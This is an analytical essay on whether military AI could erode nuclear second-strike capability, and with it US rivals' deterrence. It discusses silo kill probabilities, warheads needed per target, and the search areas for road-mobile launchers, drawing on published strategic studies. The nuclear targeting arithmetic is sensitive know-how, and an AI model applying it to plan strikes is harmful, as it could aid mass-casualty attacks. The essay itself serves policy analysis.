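# Military AI as a source of US nuclear advantage, and the arms race it could provoke

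## What counts as an advantage between nuclear-armed states?

Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and the threat of retaliation limits what even the strongest of them can do to the others. Some strategists think that artificial intelligence (AI) could weaken that limit. Software that found hidden missiles and submarines, guided interceptors or disrupted command networks might one day let the United States attack a rival's nuclear forces and suffer little retaliation. Others expect physical constraints and cheap countermeasures, such as decoys, jamming and movement, to defeat the effort. They also expect the attempt to push China and Russia towards larger arsenals and riskier postures. Both groups use concepts that strategists developed during the Cold War.

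### Retaliation and the second strike

A state can deter an adversary by denial, persuading it that an attack would fail, or by punishment, persuading it that retaliation would outweigh any gain. Nuclear weapons deter mainly by punishment, which depends on what survives the other side's strike. Strategists therefore give most weight to second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. In an interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours, the former White House official Nikita Lalwani called it the cornerstone of deterrence and said that while two nuclear powers both have it, a first strike would be suicidal. This condition, mutual assured destruction (MAD), does not require a treaty or anyone's approval.

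Advantage between nuclear-armed states depends more on survivability, the likelihood that nuclear forces outlast an attack and remain usable, than on arsenal size. A state with 1,000 warheads that would have 10 left after a surprise attack has a weaker second strike than a state with 100 warheads that would have 50 left.

Lalwani's co-author, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, applied this to bargaining. Following the theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, he argued that disputes between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power than on a "balance of nerves," meaning which side cares more about the outcome and will run a higher risk of nuclear war to get it. He gave the example of Russia. The US economy is about fifteen times larger and US conventional (non-nuclear) forces are far superior, yet Washington can press Moscow only so far on matters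 that Russian leaders regard as vital.

"Advantage" can mean more warheads, greater resolve or something else, and American officers have not settled on one meaning. In 2021 the commander of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, agreed that stockpile size was a crude measure of strategic capability. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) records that his deputy, Thomas Bussiere, said the same year that the command did not approach the matter as purely "a numbers game". People hope AI will provide a different kind of advantage, the ability to prevent or reduce a rival's retaliation.

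Winter-Levy and Lalwani see three ways a state could gain a nuclear advantage. It could destroy a rival's weapons on land or at sea before they are launched. It could disable the rival's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks and procedures that leaders use to receive warning, make decisions and send orders to nuclear forces. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop any weapons the rival still managed to fire.

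### Silos, submarines, bombers and trucks

States protect their weapons by hardening, hiding or moving them. A silo is a reinforced underground launch tube, usually for an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Satellites can photograph silos, so states protect them by reinforcing them and building many. Acton and Panda (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power*, note a common planning assumption that an attacker should assign two warheads to each silo, so every new silo would use up two more of the attacker's warheads. Better search software would add little against silos because the attacker already knows where they are.

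The size and opacity of the ocean protect ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs), which are nuclear-powered and carry long-range nuclear missiles. Bombers can disperse or take off on warning, but they are exposed while parked. *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (Kristensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ukrainian drones probably destroyed seven of Russia's Tu-95 bombers in June 2025. Crews can hide mobile launchers, the vehicles that carry, raise and fire ballistic missiles, in tunnels, beneath bridges or under netting.

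The United States can launch nuclear weapons from silos, submarines and bombers, known as the triad. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the three types arose partly for strategic reasons, but in large part because each military service wanted a share of the arsenal. The United States has no mobile launchers on land, which Winter-Levy attributed to public alarm about nuclear missiles on the roads. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China have all three types, and both put many of their missiles on trucks.

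The standard public estimates come from a team at the Federation of American Scientists. The table takes its stockpile totals for January 2026 from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. The Chinese and Russian launcher counts come from the team's two country studies, including the table *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026).

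| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Of these, deployed on missiles or at bases | 1,770 | 1,796 | about 34 |
| ICBM launchers in silos | 400 | 126 | 343 |
| Mobile ICBM launchers | none | 198 | 132 |
| Ballistic missile submarines | 14 | 13 | 6 |
| Nuclear-capable bombers | 65 | 60 | 20 |
| Warheads for shorter-range or defensive weapons | about 200 | 1,794 | about 100, on DF-26 missiles |

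More than half of the deployed US warheads, some 970, are on submarines. Russia spreads its warheads more evenly, and about three-fifths of its ICBM launchers are road-mobile. China has more ICBM launchers than either country, but it is uncertain how many of its silos hold missiles. The Pentagon assessed in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields. Kristensen and colleagues assign 601 warheads to Chinese launchers, nearly half of them for road-mobile missiles and only 72 for submarines. To find hidden weapons, the United States would therefore have to search mostly for mobile launchers in China, and for both mobile launchers and submarines in Russia.

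China keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, separate from its missiles, so its ability to retaliate also depends on bringing the two together in time. The estimate of 34 deployed Chinese warheads is very uncertain, and the arsenal is growing fast. The American and Russian figures have become harder to check since February 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range forces, expired and the data exchanged under it was no longer available.

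### Damage limitation and the promise to allies

Counterforce means targeting an opponent's nuclear weapons and the systems that control them, rather than its cities. A counterforce attack can be a disarming strike, which aims to leave the opponent unable to retaliate effectively, or it can aim for damage limitation, which means only reducing the harm a country would suffer in a nuclear war. Destroying 80 per cent of the weapons aimed at the United States would limit damage a great deal, but if the opponent had a large arsenal, the remaining weapons could still wreck dozens of American cities.

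Damage limitation is part of US war planning. Acton and Panda, who study nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, write that the plans include an option to strike an adversary's nuclear forces, command systems and political leadership pre-emptively. The planners accept that some damage to the United States is unavoidable and aim to keep it as small as possible. The Biden administration kept this mission. The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024), which summarised the administration's guidance for Congress, repeated the need for counterforce capabilities that would reduce adversaries' ability to use their weapons. Schneider (2025) quotes this passage with approval in *The Biden Administration's Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance*. Analysts at the Federation of American Scientists thought the wording left open whether US forces must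 be able to limit damage from several adversaries at once.

The wish to limit the damage from a nuclear war comes largely from extended deterrence, the US promise to defend more than thirty allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. A threat to use nuclear weapons for one's own survival is easy to believe, but a threat to use them for Estonia, Acton and Panda's example, is harder to believe because an American president would be putting American cities at risk. On this reasoning, Estonians will believe the promise only if they think the United States expects to survive the resulting war. Strategists have long disputed whether limiting the damage is possible or worth pursuing. Most other nuclear-armed states have made no such promises, and by Acton and Panda's count only Russia, apart from the United States, has pursued counterforce capabilities.

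Official emphasis may be changing. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, is leading a review of nuclear strategy, and NBC News reported on 5 August 2026 that he wanted to give damage limitation less weight without necessarily dropping it. He favours more options for limited, regional nuclear use. According to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026), he told a conference that day that nobody would be able to "absolutely dominate" because China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. That comes close to accepting mutual vulnerability with China, which US governments have traditionally declined to do. Colby also confirmed that declaratory policy, the government's public statements about when it might use nuclear weapons, would stay the same. Two senators were still asking for details of the review in a letter of 24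 November, according to Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration's tactical nuclear plans*.

The mission also affects first-strike stability, in which neither side gains by attacking first, even in a crisis. Forces able to destroy most of an opponent's missiles on the ground give that opponent a reason to fire them early. Daryl Kimball and Xiaodon Liang make this argument in the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), which calls for ending the damage-limitation requirement. Better counterforce could thus make the American promise to allies more believable but a crisis more dangerous.

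### Three theatres

The United States could fight a nuclear-armed rival in three regions, or nuclear theatres, and its position is different in each.

In the western Pacific the likely opponent is China. The United States has about six times as many warheads, but Acton and Panda see relative US conventional strength waning there, which could make Washington rely more on nuclear threats. According to Kristensen and Korda, all US shorter-range nuclear bombs are either in Europe or in storage in the United States. With none based in Asia, the United States would depend on bombers and a few low-yield submarine missiles for limited strikes in the region. China has the DF-26, a mobile missile with a range of 4,000 kilometres, and Kristensen and colleagues assume that about a third of its 300 launchers have a nuclear role. Colby has ranked this region and the Western Hemisphere above Europe in priority.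 In remarks of 17 November reported by the Bulgarian news site Actualno (2026), he spoke of "deterrence by denial" along the first island chain, the line of islands that runs from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines.

The situation in Europe is nearly the reverse. Russia is conventionally weaker than the United States, but it has the larger nuclear stockpile and a big lead in shorter-range warheads. That lead is smaller in practice than it looks in the table, because the Russian total includes weapons for naval warfare and air defence. The United States has some 100–120 bombs at allied air bases, and Britain and France have their own nuclear forces. Limiting damage would be harder here than anywhere else because Russia's long-range arsenal is roughly equal to the American one.

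The United States has its greatest numerical advantage over North Korea, which has perhaps 60 assembled warheads. Kristensen and Korda judge that North Korea had not yet fielded a missile with several independently aimed warheads by January 2026. If damage limitation is possible against any country, it should be possible against North Korea, but Acton and Panda report that some sceptics doubt it is possible even there.

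### What "military AI" refers to

The essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from the Texas National Security Review, defines AI as machines performing tasks that people once believed required human intelligence. This definition covers very different tools, which affect nuclear forces in different ways.

Much of the hope of finding hidden forces rests on pattern recognition in sensor data. Engineers train an algorithm on many examples until it can pick a launcher out of satellite images, or a submarine's faint signature out of ocean noise. How well the algorithm works depends on those examples. Task Force Ocean, a US Navy research programme, set out to build oceanographic datasets so that algorithms could outperform people at tracking. There are almost no real examples for training an algorithm to warn of a nuclear attack, so it would have to learn from simulations.

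Autonomous vehicles carry sensors, and sometimes weapons, without a crew. Drones could watch roads for longer than piloted aircraft, and underwater vehicles could patrol the straits that submarines pass through. Better software does not remove the physical limits, however. Winter-Levy pointed out that most underwater vehicles have low endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances. Autonomous vehicles can also carry nuclear weapons, as with Poseidon, the Russian nuclear-armed torpedo that Moscow claimed to have tested in October 2025.

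Decision-support software merges reports from many sources, ranks targets or proposes courses of action to a commander. Its use inside nuclear command systems appears modest. Kristensen and Korda say analysts assume AI helps mainly with maintenance forecasts, training simulators and routine monitoring, and not with launch authority, targeting or advice in a crisis, although secrecy makes this hard to confirm.

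General-purpose AI, which can follow broad instructions and take on unfamiliar problems, would matter mainly by speeding up weapons research. It might help design a better interceptor or find a new way to sense a submarine. Winter-Levy conceded that it could produce methods nobody can now anticipate, and Lalwani thought that a very sudden advance could change the calculation about deterrence. A rival with similar systems could use them to design better decoys and quieter submarines. General-purpose AI is the hardest of the four to assess, because evidence about today's image recognition or drones is little help in predicting what a research system may discover. The Texas National Security Review essay considers only algorithms built for specific tasks.

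### The two claims in dispute

One claim is that sustained American investment in these technologies would bring an outsized advantage, meaning that it would reduce rivals' ability to retaliate enough to change what the United States could threaten or resist. Winter-Levy describes the strongest version of this possibility, that if AI undermines deterrence, it could give a state unrivalled power to coerce its adversaries. He does not predict this, and he considers finding submarines in particular extremely difficult.

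The other claim is that seeking the advantage provokes rivals and weakens deterrence. Acton and Panda describe how adversaries can respond to counterforce improvements with more missiles and warheads, which could set off an arms race. The Texas National Security Review essay adds that in a crisis, a government that fears losing its second strike to AI-based tracking may feel pressure to use its weapons first. Even an investment that never yields a usable advantage could provoke these reactions, because Chinese and Russian planners have to prepare years ahead for what the United States might achieve.

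## How complete would a disarming strike have to be?

A disarming strike fails if the surviving weapons can still do unacceptable damage, and even a handful of nuclear weapons can do a great deal. In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, the American political scientist Daryl Press (2023) gives three physical reasons why disarming a nuclear rival is so hard. The weapons are small enough to hide, each is hugely destructive, and missile defences let some through. An attacker would therefore have to find and destroy nearly all of the rival's weapons.

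Strategists disagree about how close to complete a disarming strike would have to be. Some think that even a small chance of losing a couple of cities would deter almost any government. Others want retaliation to be certain and much larger, because deterrence also has to work on a desperate or enraged leader in the middle of a war. Press notes that almost all nuclear-armed governments have taken the second view of their own forces. China was the exception for years, but he thinks it has begun to build a force that could make retaliation certain. The Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel (2017) points out in *Comments on "The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability"* that a few warheads would gravely damage a large country, but an attacker needs many to target the missiles, airfields, command centres and storage sites from which those few might come.

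### Three routes that depend on each other

Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that strategists call the destruction of a rival's whole arsenal a "splendid first strike". In practice an attacker would probably combine strikes on the weapons with the two other routes to defeating retaliation, disabling the command system and missile defence. The number of warheads that reached its territory would then be a product:

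warheads arriving = warheads in the force × share that survives × share that the rival can still launch × share that gets past the defences

A method that only partly succeeds can still make another more effective. Winter-Levy suggested that even if a cyberattack on a command network only delayed an order to fire, the delay could give the attacker time to find more launchers. Press expects missile defences to "mop up" a few survivors. If a strike on 300 single-warhead missiles left 12, interceptors that stopped half of them would reduce the retaliation to six warheads. If the strike left 60, the same interceptors could stop far fewer than half, since Lalwani expects their hit rate to fall sharply against a barrage. Interception is therefore most useful to an attacker that has already destroyed almost all of the missiles.

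### Accuracy against hardened targets

Press and Keir Lieber of Georgetown University have argued since 2006 that technology is making it easier to destroy a rival's weapons. In *The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability* (2018), they argue that accurate missiles have negated hardening and that better sensors are now undercutting concealment. Cuts in arsenals since the Cold War have also left attackers with fewer targets to destroy.

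The gains in accuracy came mostly from better gyroscopes and accelerometers, and from navigation that let submarines fix their position exactly before firing. Press writes that the most advanced US ballistic missile of the mid-1980s had a typical miss distance of 183 metres, and that by 2010 the average for US missiles was 90–120 metres. New fuzes then began to correct for some of the remaining error by changing the height at which a warhead explodes. Press considers this roughly equivalent to a 40 per cent improvement in accuracy. Before the new fuzes, only about a fifth of US submarine warheads could destroy hardened targets, according to Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol (2017).

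Press calculates that two warheads from a Minuteman III, the main American ICBM, had about a 79 per cent chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and would have about a 96 per cent chance today. He assumes a yield of 335 kilotons (the explosive power of 335,000 tons of TNT) and a silo that can withstand a blast pressure of 3,000 pounds per square inch. He puts the miss distance at 183 metres in 1985 and about 120 metres now, and does not account for the new fuzes.

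Analysts make such estimates with a standard formula. Lieber and Press base theirs on an article that Davis (1973) wrote with Warner Schilling.

kill probability = reliability × (1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ miss distance)²))

The lethal radius is the distance within which the explosion destroys the target. The miss distance is a median, so half the warheads land closer than that. Reliability is the chance that the missile and warhead work. A working warhead has a 50 per cent chance of destroying the silo if the miss distance equals the lethal radius, and a 94 per cent chance if it is half the lethal radius. Accuracy matters much more than explosive power because the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield. Halving the miss distance has the same effect as making the warhead eight times as powerful.

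Assuming a lethal radius of about 234 metres and 80 per cent reliability reproduces the 1985 figure. Each warhead then has a 54 per cent chance of destroying its target, the number Lieber and Press published in 2018, and two independent warheads have a 79 per cent chance. With a miss distance of 120 metres, the formula gives about 75 per cent for one warhead, which is roughly what Lieber and Press give for a modern ICBM warhead. It gives 94 per cent for two, compared with Press's 96 per cent. Two warheads would reach 96 per cent if each had an 80 per cent chance, which is Lieber and Press's figure for the best warhead on American submarines. Press may have applied that figure to the Minuteman. The new fuzes would also raise the Minuteman to about 80 per cent, but Press says he did not count them.

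The estimates for the submarine warhead also differ. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 Belfer Center policy brief by the same authors, gives it a 90 per cent chance of destroying a silo, rather than 80 per cent. At this level of accuracy almost every warhead that works will destroy its target, so the two figures probably reflect different assumptions about reliability.

### Counting the survivors

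A few percentage points in the success rate matter because an attacker has to succeed against so many targets. The table below covers a hypothetical attack on 300 silos, somewhat fewer than China has built, with the result at each silo assumed to be independent of the others. The expected number of survivors is 300 times the failure rate. The chance that none survives is the success rate raised to the 300th power.

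| Warheads per silo and chance of success for each | Chance of destroying one silo | Expected survivors out of 300 | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at 54% (ICBM, 1985) | 79% | 63 | practically zero |
| Two at 75% (ICBM, modern) | 94% | 19 | practically zero |
| Two at 80% | 96% | 12 | about 1 in 200,000 |
| Two at 90% | 99% | 3 | 5% |
| Three at 80% | 99.2% | 2.4 | 9% |
| Four at 80% | 99.8% | 0.5 | 62% |

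The number of silos expected to survive a strike has fallen from 63 in 1985 to 12. But even a 99 per cent chance of destroying each silo would give the attacker only a one-in-twenty chance of destroying them all. About 12 silos would survive if each warhead had an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target, and about three if it had a 90 per cent chance. Lieber and Press's publications leave open which figure is right.

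An attacker could aim more warheads at each silo. Planners long thought that a third or fourth would add little because of fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion destroys or deflects the next. A warhead that explodes too far away to destroy the silo can also raise dust that shields the silo from later warheads. Lieber and Press argue that greater accuracy has almost removed this problem, because very few modern warheads land just outside the lethal radius. They either destroy the target or malfunction, usually without exploding near it. Crews can also reassign a failed missile's target to another missile within minutes, though Lieber and Press do not know whether American war plans make full use of this.

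Their model has 200 silos. A 1985 strike with two warheads per silo would have left 42 standing, and they write that a comparable strike in 2018 could have destroyed them all. If each warhead had an 80 per cent chance of destroying its silo, two per silo would still leave eight standing, so destroying all 200 must depend on extra warheads or on replacing failed missiles. But aiming four warheads at each of 300 silos would take 1,200, about two-thirds of the warheads the United States has deployed, and planners would also need some for Chinese submarine bases and mobile launchers and some to deter Russia.

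Lieber and Press say these results come from a targeting model. A real strike, they say, would also depend on the attackers' skill, the quality of their intelligence and whether the victim launched its missiles on warning, in which case the warheads would hit empty silos. Leitenberg's (2026) history of American counterforce weapons also discusses launch on warning as a constraint, along with reliability, accuracy and fratricide.

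### Errors that weapons share

The table treats the outcome at each target as independent of the others. But missiles share designs, parts, software and maps, so many of them can fail for the same reason. The best-known explanation is *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983), written when many American officials feared that Soviet missiles could destroy US silos. The usual calculation assumed that every missile worked, and gave one Soviet warhead a 63 per cent chance of destroying a silo and two warheads an 86 per cent chance. With a more plausible reliability of 75 per cent, two warheads had a 72 per cent chance.

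Bunn and Tsipis thought that even the lower figure did not fully reflect the risk to the attacker. Errors that vary at random from one warhead to the next largely average out over an attack with 2,000 warheads, so the number of missiles destroyed will be close to the expected number. But other errors, such as a slight mistake in the mapped position of a missile field or in the wind forecast, push a whole group of warheads in the same direction. These errors do not average out within the group, which makes a bad result much more likely. Bunn and Tsipis concluded that Soviet leaders could not reasonably be confident of destroying much more than half of the American land-based missiles.

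Shared errors do not always make complete success less likely. Suppose a strike on 300 silos has a 90 per cent chance of destroying every missile, and a 10 per cent chance that a hidden fault in all the attacking missiles cuts the success rate to 90 per cent, leaving about 30 survivors. The average success rate is still 99 per cent, with three expected survivors, but independent errors with the same average would almost never leave more than ten. The average does not show this risk, and Bunn and Tsipis wrote that a leader would want to know the worst plausible outcome as well as the expected one.

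The attacker also could not be sure that the chance of a hidden fault was one in ten. Bunn and Tsipis reported that a new American ICBM had 25 to 30 flight tests in the first stage of deployment and then five to ten a year. A type of missile that fails once in twenty launches would pass all of its first 30 tests about a fifth of the time. Engineers would need some 300 successes in a row to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that failures were rarer than one in a hundred. American test missiles also fly from California to Kwajalein atoll in the Pacific, so the tests cannot reveal an error that occurs only on the route to Russia or China. US missiles now check their position against the stars, which should reduce some shared errors, but a faulty fuze or a wrong assumption about silo strength could still affect hundreds of warheads.

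Winter-Levy also argued that no country can rehearse a splendid first strike against a rival's real submarines, or test malicious software on the rival's real command network, because either might look like the start of an attack.

### Where AI enters

Silos are easy to find, and accuracy against them depends mostly on guidance and fuzes, so AI would do little to change the odds of destroying them. Software might help analysts judge which of China's new silos hold missiles, which would let the US use fewer warheads. For weapons that hide or move, the chance of destroying each one is the chance of locating it multiplied by the chance of hitting it once located, and AI could affect the odds of finding it.

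If the United States could locate half of China's 132 mobile ICBM launchers at the moment of attack and destroyed every one it located, 66 would survive. If it could locate 90 per cent, 13 would survive. More accurate missiles would not reduce either number. Missing one submarine would leave more warheads intact than missing one launcher. Winter-Levy said that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, although China's six carry only about 12 each on current estimates.

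Press lists new kinds of sensor and longer periods of observation among the trends that help the searcher, and says that the computing power behind AI search algorithms may matter most. He accepts that adversaries could fool early algorithms, but expects more data and faster processors to help. He thinks none of these trends would transform the balance alone.

A search algorithm could also make the same mistake on many launchers at once. Winter-Levy noted that engineers might train one on public photographs of the launchers that China parades through Beijing. Such an algorithm might miss every launcher under a certain kind of netting, whereas human analysts working separately would probably make more varied mistakes. Its average test score would then be a poor guide to its chance of finding the whole force. Lalwani doubted that a president would accept without question an AI system's output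 that gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty.

Critics have focused on this part of the case. Carr and MacDonald, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in 2018 that the figures for silos were credible but had limited importance, since only Russia and the United States kept a significant share of their weapons in silos. They said the argument therefore depended on sensors, and that Lieber and Press had listed improvements for the side searching for weapons without comparing them with what the side hiding them could do. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, noted that Lieber and Press's most detailed evidence, a study of how much of North Korea's road network American sensors could watch, did not carry over to countries as large as Russia and China.

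Lieber and Press replied to Carr and MacDonald that many countries also keep aircraft, mobile missiles and command posts in hardened shelters. They agreed that countermeasures can work and said rich countries could protect their forces more easily than poor ones. China's new silos have since weakened one part of the criticism. The objection about sensors is still strong, because China also relies heavily on road-mobile missiles.

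Lieber and Press have become more cautious, at least on von Hippel's reading. He recalls that in 2006 they declared that Russian leaders could "no longer count on a survivable nuclear deterrent", and that by 2018 they were describing a trend towards vulnerability. In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, Lieber and Press (2016) maintained that their earlier work had, if anything, understated American capabilities, but conceded that many countries could make their forces much harder to destroy, given enough time and motivation. A lead in accuracy or sensing might therefore be temporary.

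The strongest technical objection concerns submarines. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) based their argument partly on the Cold War, when better listening equipment and data processing helped the US Navy follow Soviet submarines. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, replied that past gains do not show that further gains are possible, because physics limits the distance at which a quiet submarine can be heard over the noise of the sea. They said that any serious assessment must begin with the maximum distance at which a searcher could detect an American submarine, and that Lieber and Press had not estimated it.

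Lieber and Press had answered a similar objection from another physicist, Alvin Saperstein, in 2018. They said that the United States had at times trailed every Soviet ballistic missile submarine at sea, and that new American submarines would have to evade whatever sensors rivals developed over the next 30 to 40 years. They thought Russia and China faced a harder problem because the United States leads in undersea warfare. Their reply shows that submarines have been vulnerable before, but does not give the detection range that Snyder and Pelopidas asked for. Snyder and Pelopidas's objection also concerned American submarines, while a US disarming strike would have to find Russian or Chinese ones, which differ in noise and patrol areas.

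## Can AI find missiles that move by road?

On land, the case for an AI-based advantage depends mostly on finding nearly all of China's 132 and Russia's 198 road-mobile ICBM launchers at about the same time.

The attacker must complete four steps for each launcher. Its sensors must detect a vehicle, and its analysts must identify it as a launcher and not a crane or a fuel lorry. The analysts must then track it until a commander orders the attack, and a weapon must arrive before the crew drives away.

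Satellites would do most of the detecting, because aircraft cannot fly over Russia or China in peacetime and air defences would threaten them in a war. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that satellite cameras have the daylight and clear skies they need over land about 30 per cent of the time. They also used a year of hourly weather data to calculate that satellite cameras constantly watching four US submarine and bomber bases would have seen all four at once for only 64 hours that year.

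Radar works at night and through cloud. A radar satellite can combine echoes from successive points on its orbit into a detailed picture, which works well for parked vehicles. It can also detect vehicles moving towards or away from it, because their motion slightly changes the frequency of the echo. This second method misses a launcher that has stopped or is driving at right angles to the satellite's line of sight.

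AI would help mainly with identification and tracking. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably already collects more data from satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. Software can sort radar and optical images much faster than people can, match an image with an intercepted radio signal, and rank the roads a launcher could have taken by likelihood. Winter-Levy thought this could shrink the area to search, and so the area to attack, by orders of magnitude. AI does not change how often a given satellite passes overhead, what a tunnel or hillside conceals, or how long a weapon takes to arrive. Fetter and Sankaran put the flight time at 20 to 40 minutes for long-range ballistic missiles and hours for cruise missiles.

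### How quickly a sighting goes stale

A launcher could be anywhere within driving distance of the place where a satellite last saw it. The area to search therefore grows with the square of both speed and time:

search area = π × (speed × time since last sighting)²

| Time since last sighting | Launcher at 20 km/h | Launcher at 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 14 minutes (a submarine missile fired from 4,000 km away) | 70 km² | 270 km² |
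| 30 minutes (a typical long-range missile flight) | 310 km² | 1,260 km² |
| 48 minutes (satellites passing 30 times a day) | 800 km² | 3,200 km² |
| 4 hours (satellites passing six times a day) | 20,000 km² | 80,000 km² |

These are upper limits, since roads bend and a heavy launcher mostly has to stay on them. Even so, the largest area in the table is about the size of Scotland. When Fetter and Sankaran wrote, one commercial fleet of 21 camera satellites averaged six passes a day, and its owner planned to raise that to 30.

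If analysts and commanders need 30 minutes to turn an image into a strike order, and the attacking missile then flies for another 30, a launcher moving at 40 km/h could be anywhere within about 5,000 square kilometres when the missile arrives. If software cut the first 30 minutes to one, the area would fall to about 1,300 square kilometres. Even faster software would barely reduce it further, because nearly all the remaining time would be the missile's flight.

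An attacker could try to send updated target positions to a missile in flight. Fetter and Sankaran write that the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive information after launch, because an adversary might interfere with the signal or even divert the warhead. Ballistic missile warheads also cannot manoeuvre after they separate from the missile, about ten minutes into the flight. Unless the United States builds new missiles, it would have to cover the whole area with warheads.

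### Li Bin's twenty missiles

In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li Bin (2007) of Tsinghua University in Beijing worked out what it would take to track the DF-31, then China's new road-mobile ICBM. He estimated from photographs that the loaded launcher was 18 metres long and weighed about 56 tonnes, close to the limits for ordinary Chinese roads. He inferred that China might have given up some range and explosive power so that the missile could use those roads.

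Li assumed a force of 20 launchers, a flight time of 14 minutes and an attacker that knew where every launcher was when it fired. At China's average road density, the attacker would need two warheads for a launcher moving at 20 km/h, eight at 40 km/h and about 40 at 90 km/h, a speed he thought technically difficult for such vehicles. Dense road networks would double these numbers. Several hundred warheads would still have had a strong chance of destroying all 20 launchers, and the United States could spare that many. Li concluded that mobility alone did not protect such a small force.

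China's larger force changes that result. Attacking 132 launchers would take 1,056 warheads at eight per launcher and 2,112 at 16, which is more than the 1,770 the United States has deployed. If the flight took 30 minutes, each launcher would require about 37 warheads instead of eight. Fetter and Sankaran similarly estimate up to a dozen warheads for a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen for one that can choose between roads or leave them. An attacker would therefore need much more recent information than Li assumed, and would need it for every launcher.

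Li also asked whether the United States could get the locations at all. American planners then hoped to deploy 21 large radar satellites that could follow a launcher continuously. Li found several cheap ways to interrupt the tracking. Three-storey buildings beside a road would cut the radar's chance of seeing the launcher to less than one in four, and trees on both sides would cut it to almost zero. A launcher that turned at a busy junction would disappear for some seconds and reappear among other vehicles. A flat-sided cover could weaken the radar echo. The United States would need 50 satellites instead of 21 if the cover reduced the echo to a fifth, and 200 if it reduced the echo to a fiftieth. Li judged that the planned system could not track Chinese missiles constantly if China took such steps.

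### Seekers and hiders

The wider dispute is whether new technology favours the side that searches or the side that hides. Carr and MacDonald thought Lieber and Press had overlooked what hiders could do. They expected networked sensors to become more vulnerable to electronic warfare, anti-satellite weapons to improve, and states to put weapons on more kinds of platform, perhaps including autonomous ones.

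Lieber and Press answered that missile crews once had a simple job, because few sensors could watch large areas deep inside a country. They said crews now have to time their moves around growing fleets of radar satellites, deal with unattended ground sensors and anticipate every other way of finding them. They also cited a 1976 article's list of the breakthroughs that would make nuclear forces vulnerable to a disarming strike, and said all of them had since happened. The two sides disagreed mainly about how hard it would be to keep using countermeasures successfully.

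Thomas MacDonald then studied that question for radar satellites in *Hide and Seek*, his 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He designed satellite constellations and simulated many random trials to see how often each would detect launchers. He linked these simulations to a model of how the searcher's uncertainty about each launcher's location grew. He then modeled covering the uncertain areas with warheads and tested attacks on a peer adversary and a weaker one, using real nuclear forces as a guide.

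Tracking required 50 or more satellites, depending on conditions, and the whole system would cost on the order of a few hundred billion dollars. MacDonald also found that a number of cheap or already available countermeasures would defeat it. He thought present or future radar constellations were unlikely to meaningfully reduce the survivability of mobile missiles.

MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, extended the argument to several kinds of sensor working together. He said other scholars had implicitly assumed that crews would operate their launchers poorly. He argued that simple changes in operating habits would keep the missiles survivable today, and that technical countermeasures, some already in service, could do so into the near future. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that MacDonald's suggestions included netting over roads and dummy launchers. Crews can also drive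 only when no satellite is overhead and hide before the next one arrives. The searcher then gets no new sighting, and the area where the launcher could be grows with every gap in coverage.

His conclusion depends on crews doing these things for years and under stress. Commanders who dislike letting nuclear missiles out of sight, or who rarely practise, could do worse than modelled.

### Cheaper satellites and better recognition

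MacDonald's cost figure is the part of his result most likely to become outdated. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that designing and building 21 large radar satellites would cost $33–46 billion. According to Fetter and Sankaran, those satellites could have imaged a given area in fine detail only 20–40 per cent of the time. Covering it 75 per cent of the time would have taken 88 satellites, with each extra one costing about $1 billion. The Finnish company ICEYE has since launched 18 radar satellites that cost $5–10 million each.

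Each small satellite surveys about a hundredth of the area per orbit that a large one would, so replacing one large satellite would take about a hundred small ones, which would cost roughly the same in total, $0.5–1 billion. But a hundred satellites in different places pass overhead more often and look down from more angles, which would make it harder to hide behind buildings. Mass production could also cut the price much further. Iridium's communication satellites of the 1990s cost about $50 million each, while SpaceX's far more capable Starlink satellites cost about $250,000. If the price of radar satellites fell in the same way, perhaps with AI speeding up their design, the searcher could afford many more than MacDonald's 50. Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands could watch the Earth's surface persistently, but they still expect a capable adversary to defeat the tracking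 with camouflage, concealment and deception.

Cheaper satellites would not reveal launchers in tunnels or distinguish them from good decoys. Better recognition software might help with decoys, but it would have to be extremely accurate because launchers are rare. Suppose 132 launchers share the roads with 500,000 heavy lorries. Software that recognised 99 per cent of the launchers and mistook only one lorry in a thousand for a launcher would flag 131 launchers and 500 lorries. Other sensors could rule out many of the lorries, but the launchers would keep moving while analysts checked.

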